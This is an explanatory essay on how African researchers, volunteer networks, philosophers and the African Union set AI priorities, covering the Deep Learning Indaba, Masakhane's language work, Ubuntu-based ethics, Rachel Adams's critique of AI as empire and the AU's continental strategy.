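# African researchers and institutions on AI priorities: the Deep Learning Indaba, Masakhane, Ubuntu ethics and the African Union strategy

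## Building African research capacity: the Deep Learning Indaba and Masakhane

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies make them, mostly in the United States and China. Some researchers think these models pose an existential risk, meaning they could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The frontier safety agenda is to test and govern the models for severe dangers such as weapons assistance, deception and loss of human control. For example, the American company Anthropic (2026) tested its model Claude Opus 4.8 for skill with chemical and biological weapons, for automated AI research and for "high-stakes misalignment", meaning dangerous behaviour its makers did not intend.

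Critics say this agenda reflects the worries of rich countries, where most of the companies and testers are. Elsewhere, people mostly encounter imported AI, which may not understand their language. Safety testing is similarly skewed. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

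There is no single African view of all this. There are the views of particular researchers, volunteer networks, philosophers and governments, and they disagree.

The researchers behind the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual school and conference named after a Zulu word for a meeting on serious matters, give first priority to Africans being able to build and study AI themselves. Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria who co-founded the Indaba, wrote in *2026, the year we shine* that "We are no longer waiting for inclusion" (Marivate, 2025). He describes Africans setting agendas and building tools for their own circumstances, and asks African funders to pay for more of this work. Because this position is about who does the work and leaves open what the work should address, people who share it can disagree about whether to fear extinction from AI or to treat talk of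 it as a distraction.

### How the Indaba works

In 2016, a leading AI conference on neural information processing accepted no papers from researchers at African institutions, according to Microsoft's *Deep Learning Indaba 2018*. The founders held the first Indaba the following year. In their report on it, Deep Learning Indaba (2017), they treated students and academics as the foundation any African AI industry would need.

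The Deep Learning Indaba's main event is a week of tutorials, talks, posters and mentoring that moves from country to country. Its *Urunana Impact Report* (2026) covers the 2025 meeting in Kigali, which drew 2,974 applicants and 988 in-person attendees, 390 of them on travel grants. Local volunteers also run smaller national workshops called IndabaX. These began within months of the first Indaba and had reached 27 countries by the time of the University of Pretoria's *Go Tsamaya Ke Go Bona*. In 2025 the Indaba chose IndabaX organisers in 47 countries. Forty-four events took place, with an average grant of about $2,000, and three did not go ahead for organisational or financial reasons.

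In 2025, reviewers accepted 19 of roughly 95 papers for the Indaba's first full proceedings. The *Call for Papers* from AI4D, a programme that funds AI research in developing countries, required every paper for 2026 to have at least one African author who lives and works in Africa. This rule excludes foreign teams that have African data but no African colleague, as well as a Nigerian professor in Toronto who writes alone. But only one author has to qualify, and that author need not lead the work, so a foreign group could comply by listing a junior African researcher.

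The Indaba's organisers can count attendance, posters and mentoring pairs, but they concede that they had not systematically measured its effects on careers, leadership and institutions, which matter more. They have only now begun surveys to follow people over time. So far, the evidence that the Indaba builds research capacity consists mainly of good individual stories. Devon Jarvis, a runner-up for a 2026 Indaba award, started learning machine learning as a volunteer at the 2017 meeting and has since set up a computational neuroscience laboratory in South Africa. Several lasting research communities, in health, climate and language, also began as Indaba workshops. These are real results, though nobody can say how many of these people would have achieved as much without the Indaba.

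### "Sovereign Intelligence" in Lagos

The theme of the 2026 meeting, in Lagos, was "Sovereign Intelligence. African Scale". In policy writing, AI sovereignty usually means a country or region's ability to build, run and govern its own AI systems and data. The Deep Learning Indaba defines it as Africa's ability to make, maintain and understand its own systems and data, and to choose "its own scientific direction". This definition hardly involves governments. It reflects what a researcher would want from sovereignty, with understanding as important as ownership.

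The Deep Learning Indaba's teaching programme applied the word "sovereignty" to quite different activities. Among its *Accepted Tutorials & Skill Sessions*, one tutorial gave each participant $5 of credit on processors hosted in Africa, on the view that real sovereignty requires local computing. Another had students build a conversational agent with small open models on their own machines, so that no data left the laptop. Even a session on reading and writing research papers was presented under the theme of sovereignty. Victoria Chasi, a Zimbabwean founder of an AI infrastructure company, complained of this loose usage on the Indaba's own blog. In *The Tensions of Pursuing African Excellence in Innovation*, Chasi (2026) told the community to be clear about what it means by "sovereignty" and "our data", and to ask whether it has the infrastructure and accountability to support those claims.

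The workshops are a better guide to what people wanted to discuss, because the community proposes them. Deep Learning Indaba (2026) reported that 22 of 67 proposals were accepted, although its published list repeats two titles and so has only 20 distinct ones. Two concern climate, and others cover health, robotics, peacebuilding, intellectual property, language data and shared research infrastructure. One is about building AI agents "without frontier-model dependency".

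AI safety appears by name once, in a hands-on workshop on red-teaming "in African Contexts". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. Three more titles deal with whether AI works and whether tests of it can be trusted. None of the titles mentions weapons, loss of control or extinction.

Titles are weak evidence of content, and the tutorials make the pattern less clear. One tutorial, on model alignment, covered goal misgeneralisation (a model learning a different goal from the one its trainers meant) and how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. Three African presenters taught this standard frontier safety material alongside low-resource languages and local values. Organisers also used the Deep Learning Indaba's *Call for Workshops & Short Sessions* to invite people who study AI surveillance and had felt that the Indaba was no place for them.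 Safety is therefore on the agenda in Lagos as one technical subject among many.

### Masakhane's method

Masakhane, roughly "We build together" in isiZulu, is a volunteer network for natural language processing, the branch of AI that handles human language. Jade Abbott, a machine learning engineer, started it at the 2019 Indaba in Kenya (Fourie-Basson, 2021, *Volunteers develop first machine translation benchmarks for 30 African languages*). Its stated values include Ubuntu, the philosophy in which a person becomes a person through others. Its members want Africans to direct the research instead of serving as "observers or data providers", and they refuse to support "Parachute Research", in which outsiders arrive with ideas of no clear value to Africans.

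*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of how they work. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech for training AI. Most engineers treat this as a shortage of data, but Nekoto and colleagues call the shortage a symptom of social and historical problems. Colonial governments imprisoned authors for writing novels in their own languages, and few people from the societies that speak these languages earn doctorates. In 2018, only five of the 2,695 affiliations at the five major language-processing conferences were African.

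They then divide the work of building a translation system into roles. Content creators write texts in the language, and translators translate them. Curators choose and check the texts that go into a dataset, language technologists train a model on it, and evaluators judge the output and report back. Stakeholders, the people the system affects, create the demand. For English and French, every role has people and tools, and better systems lead to more translation and more text, which help improve the systems further. For a language like Fon, the process fails at several points at once. The writer may lack a suitable keyboard. A curator who cannot read the language will miss sentence pairs that do not match, and an evaluator who cannot read it has to rely on an automatic score.

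Masakhane's approach, called participatory research, was to fill each role with people who speak the language or come from where it is spoken and, failing that, to make sure that someone passes the knowledge on. Speakers help to choose the problem and interpret the results, as well as supplying data as they would in crowdsourcing. Masakhane recruited at the Indaba, at meetups and on Twitter, and required no qualifications. Members met online every week and voted on the agenda. Newcomers could follow a tutorial to train a small translation model on Colab, Google's online computing service, with advice from experienced researchers, some of them foreign. People could also change roles, so someone who joined because they wanted school materials in their home language could end up training the model. One translator in South Africa's parliament worked with a technologist to open up access to the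 parliament's multilingual records, which were public but hard to extract.

Within a year the network had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. They published 45 benchmarks, each a trained model with its test scores, for translation from English into 32 African languages and for a few other language pairs.

Eleven volunteers then checked the output in nine languages, a little under a third of the total, and corrected 707 machine translations in ten days. The training text was mostly religious, so they tested the models on a COVID-19 survey and on TED talks. Translations were scored with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference. The Nigerian Pidgin model scored 23 on religious text but 3 on the survey, and Dendi fell from 22 to 0.3. Yoruba rose from 39 to 86, while Igbo, with as much training data, scored only 12, which the researchers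 attributed to its many dialects. A developer who could not read these languages would have seen respectable automatic scores and released something useless. This is the study's strongest evidence for involving speakers in development.

The work by Nekoto and colleagues is weaker evidence that participation works better than conventional research. They had no comparison group and judged success by the number and variety of people, languages and outputs. Most languages had only one volunteer to do the checking. The models have also long been obsolete.

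### What current models can do in African languages

Masakhane's researchers now also test other people's models. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares models on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in English and 14 African languages, to find out which languages are ready for inclusion in safety tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 performed best.

| Task (GPT-4.1, score out of 100) | English | Average of 14 African languages |
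|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 |
| Sorting text by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| General knowledge | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 |
| Translation into the language | 73.1 | 47.3 |
| All seven | 81.0 | 67.0 |

The gap between English and the African languages is small when a model only has to classify text, but wide when it has to reason or write. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as GPT-4.1, scoring 79.7 in English and 66.5 in the African languages. The gap was much larger for open models, which anyone can download. Google's Gemma 3, for example, scored 79.5 in English and 52.6 in the African languages.

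Averages also obscure large differences between languages. Gemini 2.0 sorted text by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, and did worst in Wolof, Luganda and Oromo. When Azime and colleagues prompted an older model, GPT-4o, in Fon, Tigrinya or Bambara, it frequently failed to reply in the same language. Scores were generally higher for languages with more text on the web, though the researchers treat this correlation cautiously because it covers only 14 languages.

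These figures are a lower bound on what current models can do. The report came out in October 2026, but GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2. Progress has been fast before. On simple science questions in Amharic, OpenAI measured 6.1 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 71.4 per cent for GPT-4o, which scored 94.8 per cent in English. A reader's list of results in the Hacker News thread *System Card* gives Anthropic's June 2026 models 93.2 per cent on a knowledge test that pools languages from around the world, so today's gap in the larger African languages may be much narrower than the table suggests. The translation scores need extra caution because they count overlapping letters and words. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), which adapts open models to African languages, switched to a measure that agrees better with human judges.

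### Who gains from the data

Better models need more text and speech data, which brings two of Masakhane's values into conflict. Its members believe in sharing openly, but they also believe that Africans should keep ultimate ownership of their data and know how others use it. Once a dataset is free for everyone, the companies with the most computing power are best placed to profit from it, and few of those are African.

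In 2025, researchers at Lelapa AI, a South African company that Marivate co-founded, and their partners published the Esethu licence to try to solve this problem, along with a collection of recorded isiXhosa speech. The licence is meant to make outside companies pay for commercial use and to put the money into collecting more data, so that the community of speakers shares in the benefit. A licence of this kind depends on companies choosing to pay when they could scrape similar material elsewhere, and on somebody having the means to sue those that don't pay.

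Licences bind Africans too. Chasi warns of developers who take an open model released for non-commercial use, "add a few layers" and pass it on under looser terms. She writes that they should not be surprised if the large technology companies come after their data in return.

### Foreign money and large models

One objection is that foreigners pay for this work. The Indaba's 2025 donors include Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Apple, IBM, the Gates Foundation and the British foreign ministry. Google Research names Google as a sponsor of the Lagos meeting and lists the Indaba's sponsorship chair and two of its trustees among the roles connected with its researchers. Masakhane's 2020 study relied on Google's computing service and a Google Cloud grant. Even the case for independence has come from inside these companies. Fourie-Basson (2018) reported in *Africa needs fundamental research in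 machine learning* that Nando de Freitas of DeepMind told the 2018 Indaba audience that Africa needs fundamental research if it wants control over some of the big ideas.

The Indaba replies that no single donor supplies as much as 15 per cent of its budget, and that volunteers do the organising. Its programme also suggests some independence from sponsors. In Lagos, where Google was a sponsor, the American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a keynote on how a few powerful organisations shape AI, according to Rabothata (2026), a doctoral student in the audience. Google's list of sessions also includes the workshop on avoiding dependency on frontier models.

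So there is little sign of sponsors silencing anyone. But the 15 per cent limit is less reassuring than it seems, because it applies to each donor and not to foreign technology companies combined, and the donor list names Google and Google DeepMind separately. If several of these companies lost interest in the same year, the Indaba would be in trouble, which is presumably why Marivate wants African funders.

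The other objection, which is more serious for Masakhane, is that large general models may improve so quickly that small local ones become pointless. Some results support this. Lugha-Llama, a small model built for African languages, averaged 21.0 on the African half of AfroBench-Lite, compared with 67.0 for GPT-4.1 and 39.6 for Gemma 2, a general model of about the same size as Lugha-Llama. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) tested the AfriqueLLM models as language tutors and found them worse than the general models they were adapted from. That test was not quite fair, because it involved teaching English speakers, which the models were not adapted to do.

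Other results favour adaptation. On Cohere Labs' *NILEAGI-SUB*, a 2026 test built on Swahili school questions, an adapted version of the small Chinese model Qwen scored about 15 points higher than the original, though a difference in prompt format may explain part of the gap. Google's Gemma 4, a general model, still scored highest.

African languages also usually cost more to process, because companies bill by the token, a fragment of a word, and most models split African languages into more tokens than English. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), one of OpenAI's tokenizers uses 1.35 times as many tokens for Hausa as for English, 2.3 times as many for Zulu and 7.4 times as many for Amharic. A local model could avoid this extra cost, but a large company could too if it chose to. Gemma 4 uses only 2.5 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English.

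A locally built model for Swahili or Hausa will probably be worse than whatever Google or OpenAI releases next, so it seems worth building only if it has to run cheaply or offline. Local work matters more for smaller languages. A 2025 study by Hussen and colleagues, in the Indaba's proceedings, found that AI language models support only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Chad has 123 languages, and existing digital tools covered only two of them until Abdel-aziz Harane Abounounou, a Chadian engineer, began collecting speech in 16 dialects of the Sara family. He now has more than 68,000 transcribed clips from native speakers. A large model might one day learn Sara well, but it would need recordings like these to learn from and Sara speakers to check its answers.

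## Ubuntu ethics and the charge of empire: Sabelo Mhlambi and Rachel Adams

Sabelo Mhlambi and Rachel Adams think AI's problems have deeper causes than a shortage of African researchers and data. If either is right, training more African engineers will not be enough to fix them. Mhlambi, who founded the technology and policy company Bantucracy, blames the idea of the person that shaped AI from the start. Adams, who founded the African Observatory on Responsible AI and helped to draft the African Union's AI strategy, blames the unequal division of power between the countries that own AI and the rest.

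### Mhlambi's argument

Mhlambi made his case in a 2020 discussion paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. In its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, he writes that AI's development "has depended on the traditional Western view of personhood as rationality". On that view, the ability to reason makes someone a person, and AI developers try to give machines that ability.

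He then argues that Europeans never applied this standard to everyone. They treated Africans, indigenous peoples and women as less than fully rational, and so as less than full persons. Mhlambi traces colonial "forced markets", racism and sexism to these exclusions, and argues that they still shape the data that machines learn from. Because a machine seems rational, people don't notice that it copies old discrimination.

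Ubuntu offers a different account of the person. *From Rationality to Relationality*, as quoted in *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024), credits it with overcoming the limits of rationality by "linking one's personhood to the personhood of others". In *Research summary*, a digest of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Wright (2020) describes this personhood as a state that people maintain through their conduct towards the community and can lose and regain. Conduct that damages social progress, social harmony or human dignity counts against a person.

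If relationships make people who they are, an automated decision that damages those relationships damages the people themselves. The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* therefore argues that harms from AI, and from automated decisions in particular, are "in essence violations" of relational personhood.

Wright describes several such harms. Biased algorithms further marginalise some communities. Under surveillance capitalism, companies watch people's behaviour to predict and manipulate it. Predictive policing reduces people to data points and cuts them off from their community. Under "data coloniality", companies rearrange social life to extract more data and justify this in the name of computing, as colonisers once justified themselves in the name of progress.

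The paper ends with a sketch of an Ubuntu internet, but Mhlambi was more practical in a later interview, BU Today's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*. He wanted communities to take part in building AI, a change in who receives venture capital, wider access to technical skills, and benefits that reach the poorest. He said companies that have to choose between people and profit "have to choose people". He accepts that all this would slow things down, since a search for fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow" (Berkman Klein Center, 2020).

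Someone with no interest in Ubuntu could support all of these proposals. The first premise is also doubtful. Most current AI learns statistical patterns from data, and a model trained on biased lending records would be biased whatever its makers believed about persons. But Mhlambi's conclusion does not depend on that premise. If relationships make us who we are, damaging them is wrong regardless of how AI began. The history only explains why engineers might have overlooked this.

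Mhlambi and the Italian philosopher Simona Tiribelli later applied the argument to the principle of autonomy in *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023). They argue that AI ethics frameworks define autonomy in a way that misses many harms with colonial roots, and they propose a relational definition that draws on Ubuntu and other moral philosophy. In *Inequalities and artificial intelligence* (2023), Tiribelli argues that the usual definition treats people as autonomous if they control their data and choose rationally among options, even though oppression may already have narrowed those options and shaped what people want.

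Tiribelli makes a similar complaint about fairness. Many American hospitals used a system that judged patients' need for extra care by their past medical spending, which was lower among black patients. Engineers can equalize a system's results between groups, but this does not remove the underlying inequality. Tiribelli would rather use AI to find out why the gap exists and who keeps it going.

### An illustration: the refused loan

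Imagine a woman who sells tomatoes at a market in Harare applies for a loan on her phone. She lets the lender read her payment records and contact list. The lender's algorithm rates her as a high default risk, and the lender turns her down.

By the usual standards of individual fairness and consent, this may be acceptable. The lender should treat similar applicants alike, make no more mistakes about women than about men, explain its decision and use her data only with her permission. If it does all of this, then by these standards she has been unlucky, but nobody has wronged her.

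She still has grounds for complaint by the standards of Ubuntu. The lender used her contacts' details to judge her without their consent, and may use hers to judge other traders. Members of her savings club have trusted her with their money for years, but the lender never asked them about her. The traders supply the lender with data and interest payments but have no say in how it works. The lender could put this right by letting the club vouch for her, offering her a smaller first loan and giving the traders some control over their data.

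It is harder to say whether she should get the loan. If she really is likely to default, other borrowers will pay for it through higher interest, and they belong to the community too. Ubuntu has no rule for weighing her interests against theirs. People could also use her relationships against her. The club might refuse to vouch for her because of a family quarrel, or the lender might phone her relatives to shame her into paying.

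### Is Ubuntu too vague?

In *Ethics of AI in Africa* (2025), Kinfe Yilma of the University of Leeds makes the fullest case against relying on Ubuntu. Yilma doubts that a developer could turn "a person is a person through others" into a design. Attempts to be more specific produce lists of values like solidarity, harmony and hospitality, which are just as general. People have also applied the word "Ubuntu" to governance, reconciliation and business. That saying became its standard definition only in the early 1990s.

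The word "relational" poses a further problem. Gädeke, a philosopher who compares Ubuntu with republican political thought, points out that African, feminist, Chinese and possibly Marxist and Christian thinkers all share the label, and asks what they have in common.

*Beyond a buzzword* (2025), an essay on the University of Cape Town's website, finds that many writers on AI describe a problem, present Ubuntu as the alternative and then stop at general praise for care and harmony. It also finds exceptions, the best of which concerns consent. One person's data reveals things about others and becomes valuable only when a company combines it with many other people's, so an individual cannot properly sign it away alone. Some writers conclude that communities should govern data jointly as a commons. The Esethu licence for isiXhosa speech moves some way in this direction, though it binds people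 through contract law, whether or not they accept Ubuntu.

*Beyond the Algorithm*, a 2026 article on clinical care in Africa, describes another case, in which a system correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends a treatment with good evidence behind it. The recommendation could still be poor if it ignores the patient's family obligations, religion or ability to keep to the treatment. A good doctor anywhere would agree, so the example shows that Ubuntu can lead to sensible judgements but not that people need Ubuntu to reach them.

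The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has tried to make Ubuntu less vague by developing it into a moral theory with a basic principle. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a talk in which Metz compared it with utilitarian and Kantian ethics. In one case, where you must choose between saving your mother and saving a stranger, Metz's version of Ubuntu holds that you should save your mother because of your long communal tie with her. This answer is definite, but a loan officer who reasoned the same way would favour relatives. The theory would need a further rule about when people in public roles must set their ties aside.

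Yilma is right that nobody can build a system from Ubuntu in its current form. But "fairness" was no clearer until researchers spent years turning it into statistical measures, which still conflict with one another. Ubuntu has had far less of this work. For now, it is more useful for identifying who a decision affects than for making the decision.

### Does it put the group first?

The African Union's strategy, as Yilma quotes it, describes Ubuntu as a value that "respects collective community over individuality". A government could use that description to defend the surveillance Mhlambi condemns.

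Mhlambi's own version has a related difficulty. He objects to rationality as the test of personhood because Europeans used it to exclude people. But if people can lose their personhood by harming the community, those who speak for the community could also exclude people, starting with dissidents and sexual minorities. Wright's summary suggests two answers. The first is that someone who loses personhood is still a human being and can regain it. The second is that dignity is one of the three things that conduct must not damage, so nobody may humiliate a member of the group for the sake of harmony. Mhlambi and Tiribelli also redefine autonomy rather than reject it as a principle.

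These answers help if people accept that dignity limits what the group may do. African feminists have reason to doubt that people always will. The University of Cape Town essay discusses work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025), who argue that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can reproduce the marginalisation of women. They want to revise Ubuntu with African feminist ethics, and they draw attention to women farmers and carers whom mines and electronic waste have harmed or displaced. Their version is more attractive than one that simply praises harmony, but most of its protection for women seems to come from feminism.

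### Can it speak for a continent?

Mhlambi calls Ubuntu a sub-Saharan philosophy that many African peoples developed over thousands of years. Yilma replies that it is prominent mainly in southern Africa, and perhaps less prominent even there than its supporters think. South Africa mentioned Ubuntu in its interim constitution of 1993 but left it out of the current one. Metz's definition of African ethics also excludes about a dozen North African members of the African Union.

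Mhlambi and Yilma also disagree about history. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an interview in which Mhlambi credited Ubuntu's restorative idea of justice with helping South Africa to heal after apartheid. Yilma cites research that found Ubuntu played no significant part in the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. That would be surprising, since the commission's chairman, Desmond Tutu, was one of Ubuntu's best-known advocates.

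Yilma also looked for Ubuntu in the AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, and found traces of it only in Benin's, which does not use the word. The sample covers just the five countries that had published a strategy in English, but the finding still counts against presenting Ubuntu as the African position. The idea has had a little more influence at the United Nations. A member of the group that drafted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics says a clause on interconnected societies was meant to reflect Ubuntu, along with Buddhism and Taoism.

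Supporters can make a more modest claim instead. *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence* (2024) finds two values, relationality and human dignity, in nearly all versions of sub-Saharan ethics in the literature. Mhlambi does not want a single universal system either. He said in a talk, summarised by Wright (2022) in *HAI Weekly Seminar Series*, that "my worldview is always incomplete" and that different views could coexist.

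Yilma also asks too much by looking for values unique to Africa. Solidarity matters no less to Africans because Swedes value it too, and a moral idea can be correct without being popular. So this objection counts against calling Ubuntu "African AI ethics", but it doesn't affect Mhlambi's argument about relationships.

### What Adams means by empire

Adams's book, *The New Empire of AI*, came out in November 2024. (Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, reviewed in Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?*, is a separate book about OpenAI.) Adams is more concerned with who owns AI, who does the work and who benefits than with what a person is, a question Mhlambi's colleagues in philosophy might debate. Her introduction is titled "The AI Divide", meaning the gap between those who own and benefit from AI and those who do not.

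The University of Cape Town's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), written by the hosts of the book's launch, explains the word "empire". The hosts are sympathetic to Adams, since she is an honorary associate of their ethics laboratory. By their account, she sees AI as continuing colonial patterns of extraction, dependency and rule, along with the old claim that these benefit the people being ruled. Unlike earlier empires, this one doesn't need to conquer territory. Control comes from owning computing power, training data and algorithms, and it reaches into people's everyday decisions and emotions. States and private companies work together, as they did in earlier empires.

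Adams's argument covers the whole AI supply chain, including minerals, energy, water, code, data labelling and the disposal of equipment. In an interview for Conflict Tipping's *The New Empire of AI with Dr Rachel Adams* (2024), she discussed the harm it does to people and the economic problems of workers in poorer countries. Her book, *The New Empire of AI* (Adams, 2024), also has a chapter on language, "One Language to Rule Them All". The publisher's description calls growing inequality "the single biggest threat" to what AI could achieve, and predicts more migration, political instability and climate disasters, which would affect rich countries too.

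Mohamed, Png and Isaac read AI in a similar way before Adams. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), they proposed using the history of colonialism to foresee who would gain and lose from the technology. Shakir Mohamed co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba and works for Google DeepMind. Marivate, another of the Indaba's founders, wrote a warm endorsement for Adams's book. So people who build AI in Africa can accept much of this criticism while continuing their work.

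Adams has been warier of such combinations. In an earlier article, quoted in *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives*, she warned that decolonial thinking could become "another rationality that justifies and legitimates AI".

### How far the colonial comparison holds

The economics of AI offer a simpler explanation for much of this. Training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies can afford it, but those companies can then serve another million customers cheaply. Markets with such costs tend to concentrate, whether or not empire plays a part.

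Computing power fits the simpler explanation best. A colonial past is neither necessary for dependence nor enough to cause it. Portugal once ruled Mozambique, and both now rely on foreign companies for advanced AI. South Korea is a former colony, but its companies make memory chips that the whole industry needs.

The charge of empire only partly fits data. "Data colonialism" is the idea that companies take data from people's lives much as colonial powers took land and resources. Its best-known proponents, Couldry and Mejias (2022), acknowledge in *The Decolonial Turn in Data and Technology Research* that theories of platform and surveillance capitalism also emphasise continuous extraction. Those theories apply equally well to people in Paris or Chicago. Data also differs from land, because Hausa speakers still have their recordings after a company copies them, whereas a farmer who loses a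 field can no longer use it. But the speakers may lose control over what the company does next, as well as the chance to be paid.

AI companies buy labour where wages are low and minerals where the ore is, as companies in other industries do. The colonial comparison is more useful for explaining why wages are low and why a country exports raw ore instead of finished goods. Colonial governments often built railways and ports to carry materials out, and the pattern has lasted in many places. But governments since independence have also made their own choices, and an account that blames only empire understates their responsibility.

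The comparison with empire works best for language. Companies seeking profit will neglect people with little money, which partly explains why Hausa speakers get worse service than Danish speakers, though there are many times more of them. But we need the colonial suppression of African-language writing, which Masakhane's researchers described, to explain why there is so little written Hausa for models to learn from.

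The comparison with colonialism is weakest on intention and force. At the launch, Adams reminded the audience that colonialism produced an unequal world deliberately. AI companies can produce one without meaning to, and most people who use a chatbot in Lagos have chosen to because it helps them. According to Wright's summary of his talk, Mhlambi claims that large companies take more from communities than they give. That may be true, but showing it would require weighing what they take against what they give, including free translation and medical advice.

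### The remedy, and existential risk

According to her publisher, Adams argues that the world must halt AI's present course, change the incentives, and have AI "decentralized and decoupled from wealthier nations". The Conflict Tipping interview covered more conventional topics: international regulation, more capacity in poorer countries and stronger oversight bodies.

These proposals would take Africa in different directions. Regulation and oversight are compatible with buying foreign AI. Full decoupling would be expensive for a continent whose researchers have depended on Google's computers and whose best results in African languages come from American models. Partial decoupling looks more realistic. Open models like Qwen already let people switch suppliers, though developers abroad still decide whether to release the next one.

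The launch hosts report that Adams links talk of AI as an existential threat to humankind with the struggle between the United States and China to control the technology. It is reasonable to suspect governments of using such warnings for their own ends, but the warnings could still be true, and scientists worried about superhuman machines long before the present rivalry. Adams evidently does not think the whole subject is a distraction, as she later co-wrote an African agenda for AI safety.

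### The person or the balance of power

Mhlambi and Adams agree on much. In his Stanford talk, Mhlambi described the present as "corporate neocolonialism" and, following Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah, argued that political freedom is incomplete without economic independence. But his central argument is about how we should think of a person, while hers is about who holds power. This difference matters in the example of the tomato seller's loan.

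If Zimbabweans owned the lender, ran it on their own computers and kept the profits in the country, the charge of empire would be much weaker. Mhlambi's complaint would still apply if the lender judged the trader as an isolated set of data and never spoke to her savings club. If a company in California owned the lender, but the traders had helped to design the system and could vouch for one another, the design would meet much of what Mhlambi wants. The company could still double its prices or close the service, and the traders could not stop it.

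## What governments put first: the African Union strategy and the Global Index on Responsible AI

African governments mostly want more AI, and soon, whereas Mhlambi wants to change how we think about people and Adams wants to change who controls AI. The governments set out their joint position in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), subtitled "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity". The African Union (AU) has 55 member states, and its Executive Council of ministers adopted the strategy at its meeting in Accra on 18–19 July 2024.

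AU ministers had asked for work on a common position in 2019, but the final drafting was quick. The AU Commission, the union's secretariat, held online consultations in April 2024 and had a complete draft by May. Most contributors were officials of the AU, regional blocs or UN agencies. The acknowledgements also name three people without giving an employer: Lishan Adam, Linda Bonyo and Rachel Adams. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) credits UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, with "Technical and Financial support", while the final version mentions only technical support.

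### Development first

The strategy's summary lists five focus areas: gaining the benefits of AI, building capabilities, reducing risks, attracting investment and cooperating across borders. The main text adds governance as a sixth. The focus areas contain fifteen action areas. Eight are about using AI, building the means to develop it or paying for it, four are about governance, ethics, safety standards and false information, and three are about cooperation. Agriculture, health and education are the top sectors, with uses such as identifying crop diseases and reading medical scans.

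The AU strategy's first guiding principle is "Local First". It means people should use AI in Africa mainly to solve African problems, such as food security and water management, and that the growth of local talent is "paramount". The Indaba's founders would agree about talent, but they want researchers to choose their own scientific direction, and the AU has already largely chosen the problems. The principle has no quota or purchasing rule attached, so a ministry could buy an American system for its clinics and still claim to follow it.

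The AU also uses the term "AI divide" mostly to mean a gap in access, while Adams is mainly concerned with ownership. Africa lacks large datasets, powerful computers and trained people, and women and people without internet connections may fall further behind. The continent has 18 per cent of the world's population but had only 1.8 per cent of its large data centres in 2023. On the AU's view, the remedy is to build and use more AI, but Adams would object that a country could do that and still rent everything from abroad.

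To reduce dependence, the AU says African governments and companies should provide most of the investment, "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities". It admits that the African private sector has contributed an insignificant amount so far. The AU also asks foreign donors to help with data, computing power and skills, and proposes a regional fund that would draw on international and philanthropic money. Funding could reasonably start with foreign money and shift to African money later, but the AU sets no target for the African share, so nobody can tell whether that shift is happening.

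The economic forecasts behind the African Union (AU) strategy are weak. The AU cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that Africa could gain as much as $1.5 trillion from AI, and equates this with 6 per cent of African GDP. But it also puts Africa's combined GDP at about $3.4 trillion, which would make $1.5 trillion about 44 per cent. Another figure, $110–220 billion a year from generative AI, is based on Africa capturing 5 per cent of a worldwide gain forecast by McKinsey, though Africa's share of the world economy is nearer 3 per cent. The AU concedes that evidence on AI's impact in Africa is lacking. Development can still be the right priority, because even a small improvement in harvests or diagnosis matters a great deal where people are poor.

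### Four classes of risk

The AU sorts the risks of AI into four classes. The environmental risks are carbon emissions, electronic waste and data centres' use of fresh water for cooling, which threatens places where water is already scarce. System-level risks come from the data inside a system and include discrimination and breaches of privacy.

Structural risks concern the wider economy and society. AI could take people's jobs, widen the gap between men and women, and copy creative work without permission. The AU also puts the AI divide in this class, so it counts having too little AI as a risk. This helps explain why the strategy does not propose slowing the technology down.

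The fourth class, risks to African values, is the most distinctive. It covers disinformation and hate speech that divide communities, election manipulation, and AI systems that appropriate or misrepresent indigenous knowledge. The drafters also warn that technologies from outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty and civil liberties.

Almost all of these are deployment risks, which depend on how people use a system, which institutions use it and whom they use it on. The frontier safety agenda focuses more on model risk, the danger from what an AI model can do.

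Governments' own use of AI is a source of risk, which the strategy addresses only indirectly. It lists unlawful surveillance of citizens as a threat to democracy without saying who does the surveillance, and it also recommends AI for policing and crime prevention. It proposes some protections, including independent oversight bodies and public registers of the AI systems in use, with a way for people to complain, but each government would have to set these up to oversee itself.

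### What the AU means by safety

In section 2.4.4.2, on safety and security, the AU describes safe and secure AI as AI that keeps out unauthorised and malicious people, does not leak data, and has operators who quickly find and contain any breach. This is a definition of computer security, and a system could meet it and still deceive its users or help someone make a weapon.

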